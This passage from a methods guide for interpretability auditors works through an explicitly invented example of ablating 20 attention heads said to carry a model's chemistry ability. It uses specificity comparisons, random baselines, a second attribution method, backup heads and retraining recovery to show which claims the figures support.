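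A positive control is a case where the auditor already has good reason to expect an effect, so it shows whether the procedure can succeed. Luo and colleagues used a direction that makes a model continue English text in French, and this direction passed their full test in both models they tried. For ablation, the control could be a small model trained so that known heads do a particular task.

Which items a report needs depends on what it claims. Retraining matters little if an auditor claims only that some heads contribute to a task, but it is essential if the auditor claims that ablating them removed the ability. An auditor who leaves out an item should narrow the claim to match.

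### A worked example: 20 heads and chemistry

Suppose an auditor reports that "these 20 heads carry the model's chemistry ability". This claim and all the figures below are invented. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads. The auditor selected the 20 heads by applying an attribution method to 500 multiple-choice chemistry questions, and selected 20 heads for each of three other subjects in the same way. All four sets of questions use the same four-option format.

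The auditor then replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and tested the model on 500 new questions in each subject. The first row gives the intact model's accuracy, and the other rows give the drop in percentage points.

| Heads ablated | Chemistry | Physics | History | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 80% | 76% | 84% | 90% |
| Chemistry heads | 32 | 27 | 6 | 4 |
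| Physics heads | 28 | 31 | 5 | 4 |
| History heads | 7 | 6 | 22 | 9 |
| Reading heads | 10 | 9 | 12 | 25 |
| Random heads from the same layers as the chemistry heads (average of 1,000 sets) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Ablating the chemistry heads lowers accuracy in chemistry from 80% to 48%. None of the 1,000 random sets does as much damage, so the heads clearly matter for these questions. The specificity gap for chemistry is

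32 − (28 + 7 + 10) ÷ 3 = 17 points

which looks respectable. But the gap between the chemistry heads and the physics heads is only 32 − 28 = 4 points, and with 500 questions chance could easily produce a difference that small. The chemistry heads also do almost as much harm to physics as to chemistry. If the auditor had tested only history and reading comprehension, the claim would have looked much stronger.

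The comparison with history is more convincing. Ablating the chemistry heads harms chemistry more than ablating the history heads does, and the reverse is true for history. A shared resource alone therefore can't explain both results.

The auditor also ran the remaining checks.

| Check | Invented result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the outputs with zeros | Chemistry loses 41 points instead of 32 | The substitute value affects the size of the loss |
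| Measure the log-probability of the right answer | It falls by 0.9 nats in chemistry and 0.8 in physics | Accuracy was not hiding a large difference between the two |
| Use a second attribution method | It shares 9 of its 20 heads with the first, and ablating its 20 costs chemistry 29 points | Another list would do almost as well |
| Also ablate ten likely backups | Accuracy falls from 48% to 35%, compared with 45% for ten random heads | Other heads do some of the same work |
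| Train briefly on text without chemistry | Accuracy rises from 48% to 69%, while the intact model stays at 80% | The ablation left much of the ability recoverable |

Two random sets of 20 heads would share 20 × 20 ÷ 1,024 = 0.4 heads on average, so the two methods agree far more than they would by chance. They still disagree about most of the list, so the auditor can't present these 20 heads as the only set that matters.

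The figures would permit the following statement:

> Replacing the outputs of these 20 heads with their averages lowers the model's accuracy on new multiple-choice chemistry questions from 80% to 48%, a far larger drop than ablating random heads from the same layers causes. Accuracy falls almost as much on physics, and much less on history and reading comprehension. About two-thirds of the lost accuracy returns after brief training on text without chemistry, so other heads can do part of the same work.

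This wording replaces "carry" with a description of the damage, and "chemistry ability" with the questions the auditor used. It also makes clear that the heads are not specific to chemistry. They might help with calculation, which both sciences need. The auditor could test this by checking whether the ablation harms sums about shopping but not questions about the names of compounds.

If physics had lost only 5 points and ablating the physics heads had barely affected chemistry, the auditor could also say that the heads matter more to chemistry than to the other three subjects tested. The auditor still could not say that these 20 heads alone carry the ability, because of the results for the second method and the backups.

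The auditor could not report that the ability is gone under either set of results. Even when the backups are also ablated, the model answers 35% of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.
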